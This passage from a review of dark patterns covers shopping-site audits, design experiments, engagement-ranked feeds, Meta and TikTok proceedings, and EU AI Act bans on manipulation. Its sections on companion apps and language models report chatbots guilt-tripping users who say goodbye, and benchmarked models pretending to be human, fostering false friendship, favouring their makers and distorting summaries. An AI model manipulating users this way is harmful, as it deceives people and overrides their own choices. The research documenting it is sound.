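4. Coding. One researcher picked out 1,768 groups that might contain dark patterns. Two researchers examined 200 of these, compared their decisions and settled their disagreements, and then one of them examined the rest.

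The two coders' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74. Kappa allows for the fact that coders sometimes agree by luck:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when dark patterns are rare. Two coders who each flagged a tenth of the messages at random would agree on about 82% of them, mostly messages that neither had flagged. To reach a kappa of 0.74, they would have to agree on about 95%.

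The audit found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, or 11.1% of the sample, and more popular sites were more likely to have them. The most common were low-stock messages (632) and countdown timers (393). To check the timers, the crawler revisited the sites every four hours for five days. Of the 393 timers, 157 were false, because the timer restarted with the same offer or the offer was still available after the timer ran out.

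AI agents can now do some of the work of auditing dark patterns. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) examined how data brokers, which trade in personal information, handle people's requests to see their own data. The researchers labelled 100 brokers' procedures by hand and sent an AI agent through those of another 356. The agent was usually right when it flagged a dark pattern, but it missed many, so its estimates of their prevalence are probably too low. Several common patterns appeared only as the agent moved through a procedure, so an auditor who looked at single screens would have missed them.

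An audit can show that a design exists, but not whether it changed anyone's choice. It also reveals little about intent, since a designer might have greyed out an option through carelessness. Some false messages are harder to excuse as carelessness, such as a random number that the shop's code presents as the count of people "currently viewing" a product.

### Why the rates range from 11% to 97%

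Later audits found much higher rates than Mathur and colleagues did. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 study by Di Geronimo and colleagues that found dark patterns in 95% of 240 popular mobile apps, with an average of more than seven per app.

In early 2024, two groups of regulators carried out international sweeps for dark patterns. Officials from 27 authorities examined 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions, according to the FTC, the American consumer protection regulator. Nearly 76% used at least one possible dark pattern, and nearly 67% used more than one. A parallel sweep by privacy regulators covered more than 1,000 websites and apps, according to OAIC (2024), Australia's privacy regulator. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) reports that 97% of those used possible dark patterns.

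| Audit | Sample | Share with at least one dark pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Mathur and colleagues, 2019 | 11,286 shopping sites in English | 11.1% |
| Di Geronimo and colleagues, 2020 | 240 popular apps | 95% |
| Consumer regulators, 2024 | 642 sites and apps selling subscriptions | Nearly 76% |
| Privacy regulators, 2024 | More than 1,000 sites and apps | 97% |

Mathur and colleagues call 11.1% a lower bound because of limits in their 2019 audit, so these figures do not show that dark patterns became nine times as common in five years. The audit analysed only the text on product, cart and checkout pages. It could not search for low-contrast buttons, and the researchers found 25 cases of visual manipulation only because they happened to be reading the text on those pages. In a test on 100 product pages, the crawler reached the checkout from only 66.

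The samples also differ. Subscription sellers have more opportunity to hide a renewal price or obstruct a cancellation than shops that make one-time sales. Dark patterns vary by device too. *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces* (2026) describes a comparison by Gunawan and colleagues of 105 services, in which the mobile versions often contained more dark patterns than the desktop versions, and different ones. It also describes an audit of 57 smart-home devices, in which dark patterns were concentrated in always-on devices.

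Auditors also find dark patterns on more sites when they check for more types. Suppose each type appears on 10% of sites, independently of the others. An auditor who checks for ten types will find at least one on 65% of sites, and an auditor who checks for 25 will find at least one on 93%. A rate of 97% is therefore possible even if each type is fairly uncommon. Some of the dark patterns may also be mild. The regulators who examined subscriptions counted "possible" dark patterns, and according to beSpacific's *Results of Review of Use of Dark Patterns Affecting Subscription Services, Privacy*, nobody reported whether the practices were illegal.

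Rates for a single type are easier to interpret. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026) measured 19 types of dark pattern on the cookie banners of about 14,000 popular websites and found large differences between Europe, the United States and a worldwide sample. After large fines, banners whose only button was "accept" had disappeared, but newer designs had emerged.

### What the designs do to people's choices

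The best-known experiment is in Luguri and Strahilevitz's *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). The researchers randomly assigned Americans to receive a plain offer of an identity-theft protection plan, one with a mild dark pattern that made the plan harder to decline, or one with an aggressive dark pattern that made it harder still. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed their own money was at stake. The researchers never charged them and explained the deception afterwards.

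In slides presented to the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022), Strahilevitz reported acceptance rates of 11% for the plain offer, 26% for the mild dark pattern and 42% for the aggressive one. Some people dropped out, especially in the aggressive group. Counting them all as refusals changes the rates to 11%, 25% and 37%. This adjustment is sensible because people who abandon an exhausting form are probably the ones who least want the product, so leaving them out would exaggerate the effect. Leaving out timed-out trials had the same result in the experiments on gaze and moral choices.

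The effect is large even by the cautious figures. The mild design persuaded about 14 more people in every 100, and it used no information about them. Less educated participants were significantly more susceptible to it. Other studies have found no link between education and the ability to detect dark patterns, but people can detect a dark pattern and still give in to it. If the difference in susceptibility is real, a company could exploit it by aiming a mild design at groups with less education, which would take far less data than modeling each person's gaze.

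The aggressive design provoked a strong backlash but the mild one did not, so a company that cares about its reputation has a reason to prefer the mild design, even though it gets fewer people to accept.

In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz compared individual techniques. Hidden information (such as Ana's hidden renewal price), trick questions and obstruction worked especially well, while messages urging people to act at once did not make them more likely to buy a costly service. Yet countdown timers were among the most common patterns in the 2019 audit, so the patterns shops use most are not necessarily the most effective.

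In the test shop built for *Dark Patterns in Online Shopping* (2021), over 11% of participants accidentally bought a product that the shop had slipped into their basket. More than 68% of those who saw the manipulative version of the shop rated this trick highly annoying. Participants who were more interested in technology were no better at recognising dark patterns.

Evidence on visual prominence is less consistent. *Cookiescanner* (2023) summarises three sets of experiments on cookie banners. Utz and colleagues found in field experiments that preselected boxes and highlighted buttons made people more likely to consent. Graßl and colleagues could not confirm the effect of highlighting, and suggested that people had grown used to it. Berens and colleagues also found no effect of highlighting, but found a strong effect from showing the "decline" option as a text link instead of a button. Perhaps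 people who expect a button easily find a dull one, but don't recognise a link as the same kind of choice.

*Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) criticises experiments of this kind because researchers invent the banners and many participants accept out of habit. It instead takes banners from real websites and calculates how strongly each button stands out. This method works like a saliency map and needs no participants, so an auditor could apply it to thousands of sites. However, it measures only the imbalance between the buttons, not how that imbalance affects people.

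Eye tracking could help explain why people accept. Someone who never looked at "decline" may have missed it, while someone who looked at it for a full second and still accepted was probably in a hurry or didn't mind. A record of clicks would not distinguish the two. But people can look at something without noticing it, as most of the radiologists who missed the gorilla did, so researchers would also have to ask people afterwards which options the banner had offered.

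### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Dark patterns can depend on timing as well as layout. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer conversation with an AI friend or partner, and many earn more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six of these apps reply when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the app before sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two researchers coded the replies to these farewells, 200 from each app.

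PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of the farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental wellbeing, never did. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average without Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, others hinted that the user was about to miss something, and a few described the character grabbing the user by the arm.

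The researchers then tested replies like these on 1,161 people, who talked with a specially built chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye. After a neutral reply, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for another 16 seconds. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they sent an average of 3.6 more messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The four other tactics kept people for 42 to 63 seconds.

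The paper describes the largest effect as up to 14 times more engagement, which sounds more dramatic than three extra messages. Part of the difference may also come from ordinary manners, because "take care" closes a conversation and "one more thing" invites the other person to ask what it is. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that about three-quarters of the people had repeated that they were leaving. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger prompted some of the messages that followed the more forceful replies, but enjoyment did not explain the extra time.

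None of this required a profile of the user. The simulated users were new to the apps, and in another experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. The only personal information the tactic requires is that the user wants to leave, which users reveal when they say goodbye. In three sets of real conversations, between 12% and 23% included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

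De Freitas and colleagues also asked 1,137 people to imagine receiving these replies from a company's app. On a 100-point scale, their inclination to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral reply, 43 after "one more thing" and 74 after the arm-grabbing reply. The "one more thing" reply, which held people longest, therefore did the least damage to the company. As with the identity-theft plan, customers' anger does little to protect them from manipulation they don't mind or don't notice.

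The researchers do not know whether the companies wrote these tactics into their apps or the models learned them in training. The difference between Flourish and the other apps suggests that a company can avoid these tactics.

### Dark patterns from language models

Kran and colleagues tested whether general-purpose language models use manipulative tactics in conversation. They wrote 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of behaviour, including favouring the developer's own products, pretending to be human and fostering a false friendship with the user. The 14 models tested showed the targeted behaviour in 48% of conversations on average, from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The most common behaviour, at 79%, was changing the meaning of a text the user had asked the model to summarise or rephrase.

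Because the prompts were meant to elicit bad behaviour, 48% is not the rate that ordinary users would encounter. Newer models have since replaced all 14 tested models. Three of those tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, also judged the responses, and Gemini was more lenient than the other two when it assessed whether models from its own family favoured their maker. One category, harmful generation, includes helping with crimes, which most people wouldn't call a dark pattern. The benchmark tests what a model writes in a conversation, so it doesn't cover design choices such as where a price appears on a page.

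Chen, Shen and their colleagues asked four language models to write code for 15 common parts of an online shop, such as a search panel or a form for cancelling a membership. Some prompts told the model to serve business interests, for example by maximising sales, some told it to follow principles of good design for users, and some mentioned neither. Four designers examined the 1,080 results by hand and found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of them.

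Business prompts raised the rate of deceptive designs by 15.8 percentage points compared with neutral prompts, while user-centred prompts lowered it by only 5.8 points. Since each group had the same number of results, the rates must have been about 68% for business prompts, 52% for neutral ones and 47% for user-centred ones. The models therefore produced deceptive designs about half the time without being asked to favour the business. In an earlier study by Krauß and colleagues, 20 people created shop pages with ChatGPT, and every page contained at least one dark pattern, but the study's instructions included increasing purchases or newsletter sign-ups.

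Some of these designs may be omissions. The designers counted a shopping cart with no way to remove an item as a dark pattern, and a short piece of sample code might just have left that button out. But the most common strategy was interface interference, often through colour or by hiding essential information. A developer who accepted the first page a model wrote could therefore give Ana's shop a badly placed renewal price. As with the optimiser, nobody would have asked for that layout, but this model would have had no information about Ana.

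Prompts can reduce the problem. In a second study of 216 components, instructions that included human values worked better than instructions that focused on usability or told the model to avoid deceptive designs. Repairing existing pages may be harder. Chen and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o removed possible dark patterns from website elements in 45% of cases and sometimes added new ones.

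### Pages that differ from person to person

The strongest hint of personalised dark patterns in these audits comes from a company's advertising. Mathur and colleagues identified 22 companies that supplied shops with ready-made notifications about other customers, such as "35 people added this item to cart". One of them, Qubit, advertised notifications tailored to users' preferences and backgrounds. The crawler found Qubit's software on 25 shopping sites, but this doesn't show that any of them used the tailoring, or that tailored notifications led to more sales than ordinary ones.

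The audits were not designed to detect personalised tactics. Mathur and colleagues ran their crawler from a single university campus, on two computers. They had it revisit some sites to check whether a timer restarted. Repeat visits can reveal that a page changes over time, but not that it differs between customers. De Freitas and colleagues opened new accounts or fresh conversations so that earlier chats could not affect the replies. This is a good way to measure an app's default behaviour, but it removes the information that a personalised tactic would use.

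Suppose the coffee shop prints the renewal price next to the "subscribe" button for every new visitor, and moves it only after learning where a customer tends not to look. Ana gets the price at the lower left, Tom gets it at the upper right, and Maya, who reads everything, still gets it next to the button. A crawler with no history would record an honest page. An auditor who used Ana's account would see a price in ordinary type at the lower left, and might well approve the page. The shop manipulates customers by fitting each page to what that customer overlooks, so an auditor would have to compare many customers' pages and know something about their habits to detect it.

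Repeated visits help an auditor find a manipulative page only if the shop chooses at random who sees it. If the shop showed the page to a random 5% of visitors, an auditor who made 20 independent visits would have a 64% chance of seeing it at least once. But if the shop showed it only to people with a year of purchases who habitually skip small text, a crawler without that history or habit might not see it in a thousand visits.

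The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that personalised dark patterns are rare. But a company may not need them to increase sales, since the mild design in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment more than doubled acceptance without any personal data. The coffee shop could put the price at the lower left for everyone and still mislead Ana. Personalising the page might be more useful for avoiding complaints, because customers like Maya, who would have noticed the trick and reported it, would never see it.

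## What products on the market measure and optimise

The audits found no dark patterns adapted to one person, but billions of people use feeds that adapt to each user. A feed like TikTok's uses what someone has watched or skipped to predict how long they will watch a video, which doesn't require eye tracking. Some headsets track the wearer's eyes, but there appears to be no documented case of a company using a model of one person's gaze or perception to change that person's choices.

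### What phones and headsets record

An app can log how long a post stays on the screen (its dwell time), when someone stops scrolling and which part of a video they replay. This takes almost no extra work, because the app already keeps track of what it displays. Dwell time is a rough measure of attention. If someone puts down their phone to answer the door, for example, the app may record three minutes spent on one post. But these errors are largely unrelated to the post's content, so they matter less once the app has thousands of records.

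Software can also use a phone's front camera to estimate where someone is looking, though less precisely than a laboratory eye tracker. If the estimate is typically off by 2 centimetres, the coffee shop's app could detect whether Ana was looking at the top or the bottom of her screen, but not whether she had read the renewal price or the line above it. Logging her scrolling is easier and less conspicuous, because the app would need her permission to use the camera, and recent phones show a light or symbol while the camera is on.

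Headsets with eye tracking have cameras close to the eyes and can measure gaze much better. They use gaze to let wearers select things by looking at them, and to save computing power by drawing in full detail only the part of the scene the wearer is looking at. The makers have different rules about sharing this data with apps. When Apple launched the Vision Pro in 2024, it said that apps would receive only what the wearer selected, not where they were looking. Meta's Quest Pro, released in 2022, could give apps an estimate of the wearer's gaze if the wearer agreed, while the camera images stayed on the headset. Google's Android XR also requires apps to ask for permission.

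Under Apple's rule, the coffee shop would learn that Ana pressed "subscribe" but not that she had skipped the price. Under the other two, it could learn both if she had allowed eye tracking for some other reason, such as choosing items by looking at them. The rules are as the companies describe them, and a software update could change them.

Gaze data can reveal what someone wants to buy, and a long record could also suggest their other interests. Eye movements are distinctive enough that researchers have built systems to recognise people by them, so removing a name from a gaze record may not make it anonymous.

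Inferences about health are more sensitive. Suppose the classifier that identified autistic viewers with 82% accuracy, in a group where about half were autistic, was equally accurate for both autistic and non-autistic people among 10,000 headset users, of whom 200 were autistic. It would correctly flag 164 autistic users and wrongly flag 1,764 others, so only about one in twelve of those flagged would be autistic. The list would be useless for diagnosis, but an advertiser might still want it because autistic people would be about four times as common on it as among users in general.

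### How a feed predicts what one person will watch

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, describe what two well-known feeds predicted. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. TikTok's reportedly predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it. The details vary and companies keep many of them private, but a video feed of this kind works roughly as follows:

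1. It gathers candidate videos, some from accounts the user follows and some from elsewhere.
2. It turns the user's history of watching, skipping and liking into a list of numbers, much like the viewer embedding in a gaze model.
3. A neural network combines these numbers with information about each video. It estimates how many seconds this user will watch, and how likely they are to like the video or comment on it.
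4. The feed combines the estimates into a score and ranks the videos by it:

   score = predicted seconds + a × chance of a like + b × chance of a comment

5. It shows the user the top videos, records what they do and uses the results to improve its next predictions.

The company chooses a and b. If a is 10, a certain like counts as much as ten more seconds of watching.

These invented figures show what the feed gains from predicting each person separately. They give the number of seconds for which Tom and Maya would watch three videos:

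| Video | Tom | Maya | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football goals | 21 | 4 | 12.5 |
| Bread recipe | 6 | 19 | 12.5 |
| Comedy sketch | 16 | 13 | 14.5 |

A feed ranked by average watch time would start with the comedy sketch for both Tom and Maya, and they would watch for an average of 14.5 seconds. A feed ranked by each person's predicted watch time would show Tom the football and Maya the recipe, and they would watch for an average of 20 seconds, 38% longer. A company can measure its real gain from individual prediction by giving some randomly chosen users a feed ranked for the average person, but companies seldom publish such tests.

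The model behind a video feed is a model of attention because it predicts what a person will select from what is on offer. A gaze model predicts which part of a picture someone will look at, while a feed's model predicts which video will keep them from moving on to the next one. The feed's prediction is more useful to a platform that sells advertising between videos.

Feeds are also probably the most widely used individual models of attention. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) cites figures showing that more than 5 billion people use social media, for over two hours a day on average. Someone who spends two hours on videos and watches each for 20 seconds gives the feed 360 new measurements a day. EyeFormer, by comparison, needed 50 eye-tracker recordings from each new viewer.

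### What the ranking selects

Predicting what people will watch is different from predicting what they want to see. Milli and colleagues compared the two on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and, for each user, collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the tweets in random order.

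The tweets that the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average selected tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the recent ones. The selected tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side (0.24 standard deviations each), and they made users feel worse about that side (0.17). The researchers had registered predictions of these effects in advance. They had also expected the selected tweets to leave users happier and less angry, sad or anxious. Users did report more happiness, but they also reported more anger, sadness and anxiety.

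Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the platform's algorithm selected. They also cite randomised experiments in which people spent more time on Twitter when the algorithm ranked their tweets. A ranking can evidently hold people's attention longer without giving them more of the political content they say they want.

The researchers also asked people what they wanted to see, because comparing the algorithm with a chronological feed doesn't by itself show that the algorithm exploits a weakness. Users might like the angriest posts from the accounts they follow and have no other way of asking for them. The answers are imperfect evidence, since some people may be reluctant to admit that they enjoy political insults. A third timeline, built from the tweets each user said they valued most, contained less anger and hostility but may also have reinforced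 users' existing opinions.

The audit doesn't measure the gain from personalisation, because the chronological timeline was also personal, drawn from the accounts each user had chosen to follow.

### Using an app for longer than intended

A feed could also work against people's reasoning by keeping them watching after they meant to stop. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied how often people use social media for longer than they want to. In 2020 they installed a tracking app on the phones of about 2,000 American adults and measured their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

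Some participants received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. They cut 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that using them is partly a habit.

Other participants could set daily time limits in the tracking app, which blocked an app when its time ran out. 89% of them set limits without being paid to, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. People who always stopped when they meant to would have little reason to pay for it.

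Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that people would use social media 31% less, a reduction of 48 minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. The estimated reduction was under ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. Their paper, *Digital Addiction* (2022), also found evidence that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems and pay little attention to how habits form.

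The 31% depends on the model's assumptions as well as the experiments. The researchers recruited people through Facebook adverts and guided them through setting limits, which probably made the limits more effective. But adjusting the sample to resemble American adults raised the estimate, and short videos have become much more popular since 2020. Overuse also doesn't mean people would be better off without social media. The researchers put the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year in the United States, and cite estimates that a single platform gives its users between $50 billion and over $300 billion of value a year.

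Someone who plans to stop at ten o'clock and is still scrolling at midnight has acted against their better judgement, which Noggle would recognise as one result of manipulation. But people also overuse email and television, and the experiment didn't change how any app ranked its posts, so nobody can tell from it how many of the 48 minutes come from personalised ranking.

### Measuring and predicting attention to adverts

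Advertisers pay for attention but have usually measured only whether an advert could be seen. The Media Rating Council, an American industry body, counts an ordinary online advert as "viewable" when at least half of its pixels are on screen for one continuous second, even if nobody looks at it. For video, the minimum is two seconds.

Newer attention metrics estimate whether anybody looked at an advert. They combine signals such as the advert's size, how long it was on screen and how fast the user was scrolling. Some firms check these estimates against eye tracking from paid volunteers. In 2025 the Media Rating Council and the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association, published draft guidelines for measuring attention through device signals, eye tracking, bodily responses and surveys. A common definition makes it easier to compare firms' scores, but it doesn't guarantee that a higher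 score leads to more sales. Many of these scores rate a position on a page, so, like saliency maps, they describe how the average viewer will respond.

Other software predicts the response to an advert before anyone has seen it. MediaPost's *AI Tool Uses Human Emotion To Predict Ad Outcomes* (2026) reports on a tool that predicts within minutes how an advert will match people's emotions, based on "millions of possible responses". The number of responses is weak evidence of accuracy. As with neuromarketing, a convincing test would need an outside researcher to check forecasts made before the adverts ran.

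Software can also produce the adverts it tests. Google's responsive search adverts let a company supply up to 15 headlines and four descriptions, and Google's software chooses which to show. A full set allows 32,760 versions of an advert with three headlines and two descriptions, counting each order separately. Language models can write the headlines as well. A system that learns from clicks might settle on a misleading version that nobody asked for.

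Such a system can choose a different version for each person or one version for everybody. In the persuasion trials, tailoring a message to the person added little to the effect of a good general message. Much of the benefit of automation may therefore come from testing thousands of versions to find one that works on most people.

### Evidence from the trials over addictive design

A company could build an engaging feed without meaning to keep people for longer than they want. The best evidence of companies' aims comes from internal Meta documents that lawyers produced in American courts in 2026. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a 2015 email that the goal for 2016 was to increase users' time by 12%, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* reports that a 2016 email gave Instagram's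 overall goal as "teen time spent". Slides about the company's plans for 2017 listed time spent as a "top line goal" and "under 13s" as a "big bet", according to the legal news service MLex.

In a deposition shown to a New Mexico jury, Zuckerberg agreed that time spent had been one of Meta's major goals but said the company had focused on other measures since about 2017 (Lee 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*). He also rejected the word "addictive". But Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* describes later internal "milestones" in which daily use of Instagram rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026. These figures are weaker evidence of intent than the earlier emails, because a milestone might be a forecast rather than a target. Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find Instagram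 valuable. If Allcott and colleagues are right that people would rather have spent about a third of that time on something else, it is a poor proxy.

George Volichenko, a former employee who worked on Instagram's mental well-being team in 2022 and 2023, testified in Oakland that the team wanted to turn on break reminders by default for younger teenagers. Few people turn on such a feature themselves. The team didn't get approval because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable", according to Ortutay (2026), in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*. Those metrics measured how long and how often people used Meta's products. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, objected that the lawyers were focusing on one safety feature out of many. Meta has since made the reminders the default in its accounts for teenagers.

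If Volichenko's account is accurate, Meta knew that a default setting would affect how long teenagers used Instagram and chose the default that kept them on it longer. That decision applied to everyone and did not require a model of any individual.

Courts have had little chance to settle these questions. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. Scientific American reported that the design features at issue included infinite scroll and autoplay. Meta appealed, and BNN Bloomberg's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) quotes its argument that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". The verdict concerned one person, and negligence doesn't require intent to addict anyone. Meta later settled with the plaintiff in a second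 Los Angeles case during jury selection, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*.

In August 2026, eight days after the Oakland trial began, Meta and 51 attorneys general proposed a settlement. Its terms, listed in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), would let users under 18 choose a feed that isn't personalised. If a court approves the settlement, this option could help researchers estimate the individual gain. They would have to assign the feeds at random, though, because teenagers who choose the unpersonalised feed may already be trying to spend less time on Instagram.

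### The European Commission's findings on TikTok

In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design is addictive, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its "highly personalised" recommendations. It relied on TikTok's internal data and documents, published research and interviews with experts. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) says that TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night and how often people opened it, and that its tools for limiting screen time are too easy to dismiss. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

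Three of the four features work the same way for everybody. In November the Commission made a separate preliminary finding about the fourth, the recommendations in TikTok's "For You" feed. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one kind of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission thinks this can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that, according to officials, the finding was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations, and TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the problems.

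This effect is plausible because of how feeds learn. Someone who is unhappy may watch a sad video to the end because it upsets them, and a feed that optimises for watch time will then be more likely to show them another. The feed can exploit the person's state without any representation of unhappiness. Both findings are preliminary, and neither announcement includes an estimate of how many people this happens to or how much it harms them.

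The Commission's findings and the trial evidence concern watching time, notifications and defaults. Neither describes a product that uses a model of one person's gaze, or of how that person sees ambiguous images, to influence a choice. The most promising place to look would be a headset app that sells something and has permission to track eyes. An auditor could create two accounts that differ only in their gaze history, open the same page in both and compare where the prices appear.

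## Laws against manipulation and on attention data

A headset app that used its wearers' gaze to sell them things might break several laws. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI only if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm, which an ordinary purchase seldom does. Consumer law requires less proof and would apply more easily to such an app. American regulators also rely mainly on consumer law, and the new state laws on neural data mostly don't cover gaze or predicted brain responses.

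Suppose Tom visits a watch shop in a virtual reality headset. He has allowed eye tracking so that he can pick things up by looking at them. The shop's software has learned from his earlier visits that he is most likely to accept a discount just after his eyes return to the same watch for a third time. It waits until then to offer him 10% off for the next minute. The discount is genuine, and Tom buys the watch for €400 without being told what triggered the offer.

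### The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, bans manipulative techniques. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the ban. They are not binding, and the Commission notes that authoritative interpretation is up to the EU's Court of Justice.

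A regulator would have to prove every element of the ban:

| Element | In the watch shop | Difficulty of proof |
|---|---|---|
| A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | The software times the offer to Tom's gaze without telling him | Moderate, if the regulator can get the software's records |
| Material distortion of behaviour, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Tom has a minute to decide, but knows the price and can see the watch | High |
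| A decision the person would not otherwise have taken | Tom might have bought the watch anyway | High for one customer, lower for a group |
| Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Tom has spent €400 on a watch he may like | Very high |

The guidelines' examples of subliminal techniques include briefly flashed images and misdirection, which means drawing attention to one thing so that people don't notice another. Misdirection describes Ana's page quite well, provided that an AI system arranged it, but not Tom's discount, which he sees clearly. Cohen uses the philosopher Radim Bělohrad's distinction between the content of an influence and the intent behind it. Tom knows the content of the offer but not why it appeared when it did, so "purposefully manipulative" fits his case better than "subliminal".

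Even the term "subliminal" is hard to apply. Cohen points out that the threshold of conscious perception differs between people and changes with tiredness, hunger and age, so a message that one person notices might be subliminal for another. A court would have to decide whose threshold to use and at what point in time.

The ban could cover the optimiser that moved Ana's price, even if the shop had only told it to sell more watches. Although the Act uses the word "purposefully", it covers techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, and the guidelines state that a system can learn manipulative techniques that nobody asked for. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban also protects people who know that a technique is subliminal but can't resist its effect.

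The second element makes it hard to use the ban against the watch shop, because Tom has all the information a buyer normally needs. A regulator could argue that the one-minute limit stopped him from comparing prices elsewhere, but a shop assistant who offers a discount to a customer on the way out does much the same thing. Ana's case is stronger because she did not know the renewal price.

It is also hard to prove that the timing caused any one customer to buy. Suppose the shop makes its offer to 1,000 customers at random moments and 80 buy, then times the offer to the gaze of another 1,000 and 100 buy. Assuming the timing put nobody off, it caused about 20 of those 100 sales, but nobody can tell which 20, so the chance that it changed Tom's decision is only about one in five. A regulator might do better by relying on the Act's reference to "a group of persons", since the timing clearly changed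 what the group did. The regulator would need the shop's own test results, which the shop has no reason to publish.

The harm requirement is probably the hardest to meet. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, says that significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The guidelines tell regulators to consider how severe, widespread, lasting and reversible the harm is, and how vulnerable the people are. Buying a €400 watch is unlikely to qualify on its own, especially since EU law usually lets people return online purchases within 14 days. It might qualify if the shop repeatedly sold watches on credit to people already in debt. It is less clear whether a small loss to each of a million customers would qualify, but the Act mentions harm to a group, so a regulator could try adding the losses together.

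The same recital supports the case against the shop by naming virtual reality as a technology that could make manipulation easier, because it gives more control over what people see and hear. But it also weakens the case by saying that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not harmful manipulation in themselves if they comply with the law.

### The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

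Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's or group's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system also materially distorts behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It doesn't require a hidden or deceptive technique, so a fully transparent offer could violate it.

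Tom's habit of looking back at a watch before he buys it has nothing to do with his age, health or finances, so the ban doesn't protect him. It might apply if the shop worked out from gaze that some customers were autistic and timed its offers to exploit this. That could be hard to prove, because software trained only on gaze and sales might treat autistic customers differently without recording a diagnosis, and the regulator would have to show that the weakness the software exploited was due to the disability.

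Cohen objected to the 2021 draft of this ban for a similar reason. The draft protected groups defined by age or disability, and implicitly treated everyone else as able to resist. Cohen argued that this overlooks machine learning's new ability to find a weakness peculiar to one person. A vulnerability can also arise from the combination of a person and a system. For example, someone who copes well with ordinary shops may still be vulnerable to one that has studied their eye movements.

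The adopted Act addresses part of this criticism. It adds social and economic situations to the list and mentions the vulnerabilities of individuals as well as groups. More importantly, the ban on manipulative techniques now covers more than subliminal ones and protects everyone. A regulator could use it if an AI system exploited Ana's habit of overlooking one corner of the screen. But the regulator would have to prove that the technique was manipulative and impaired her ability to make an informed decision, which the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities doesn't expressly require.

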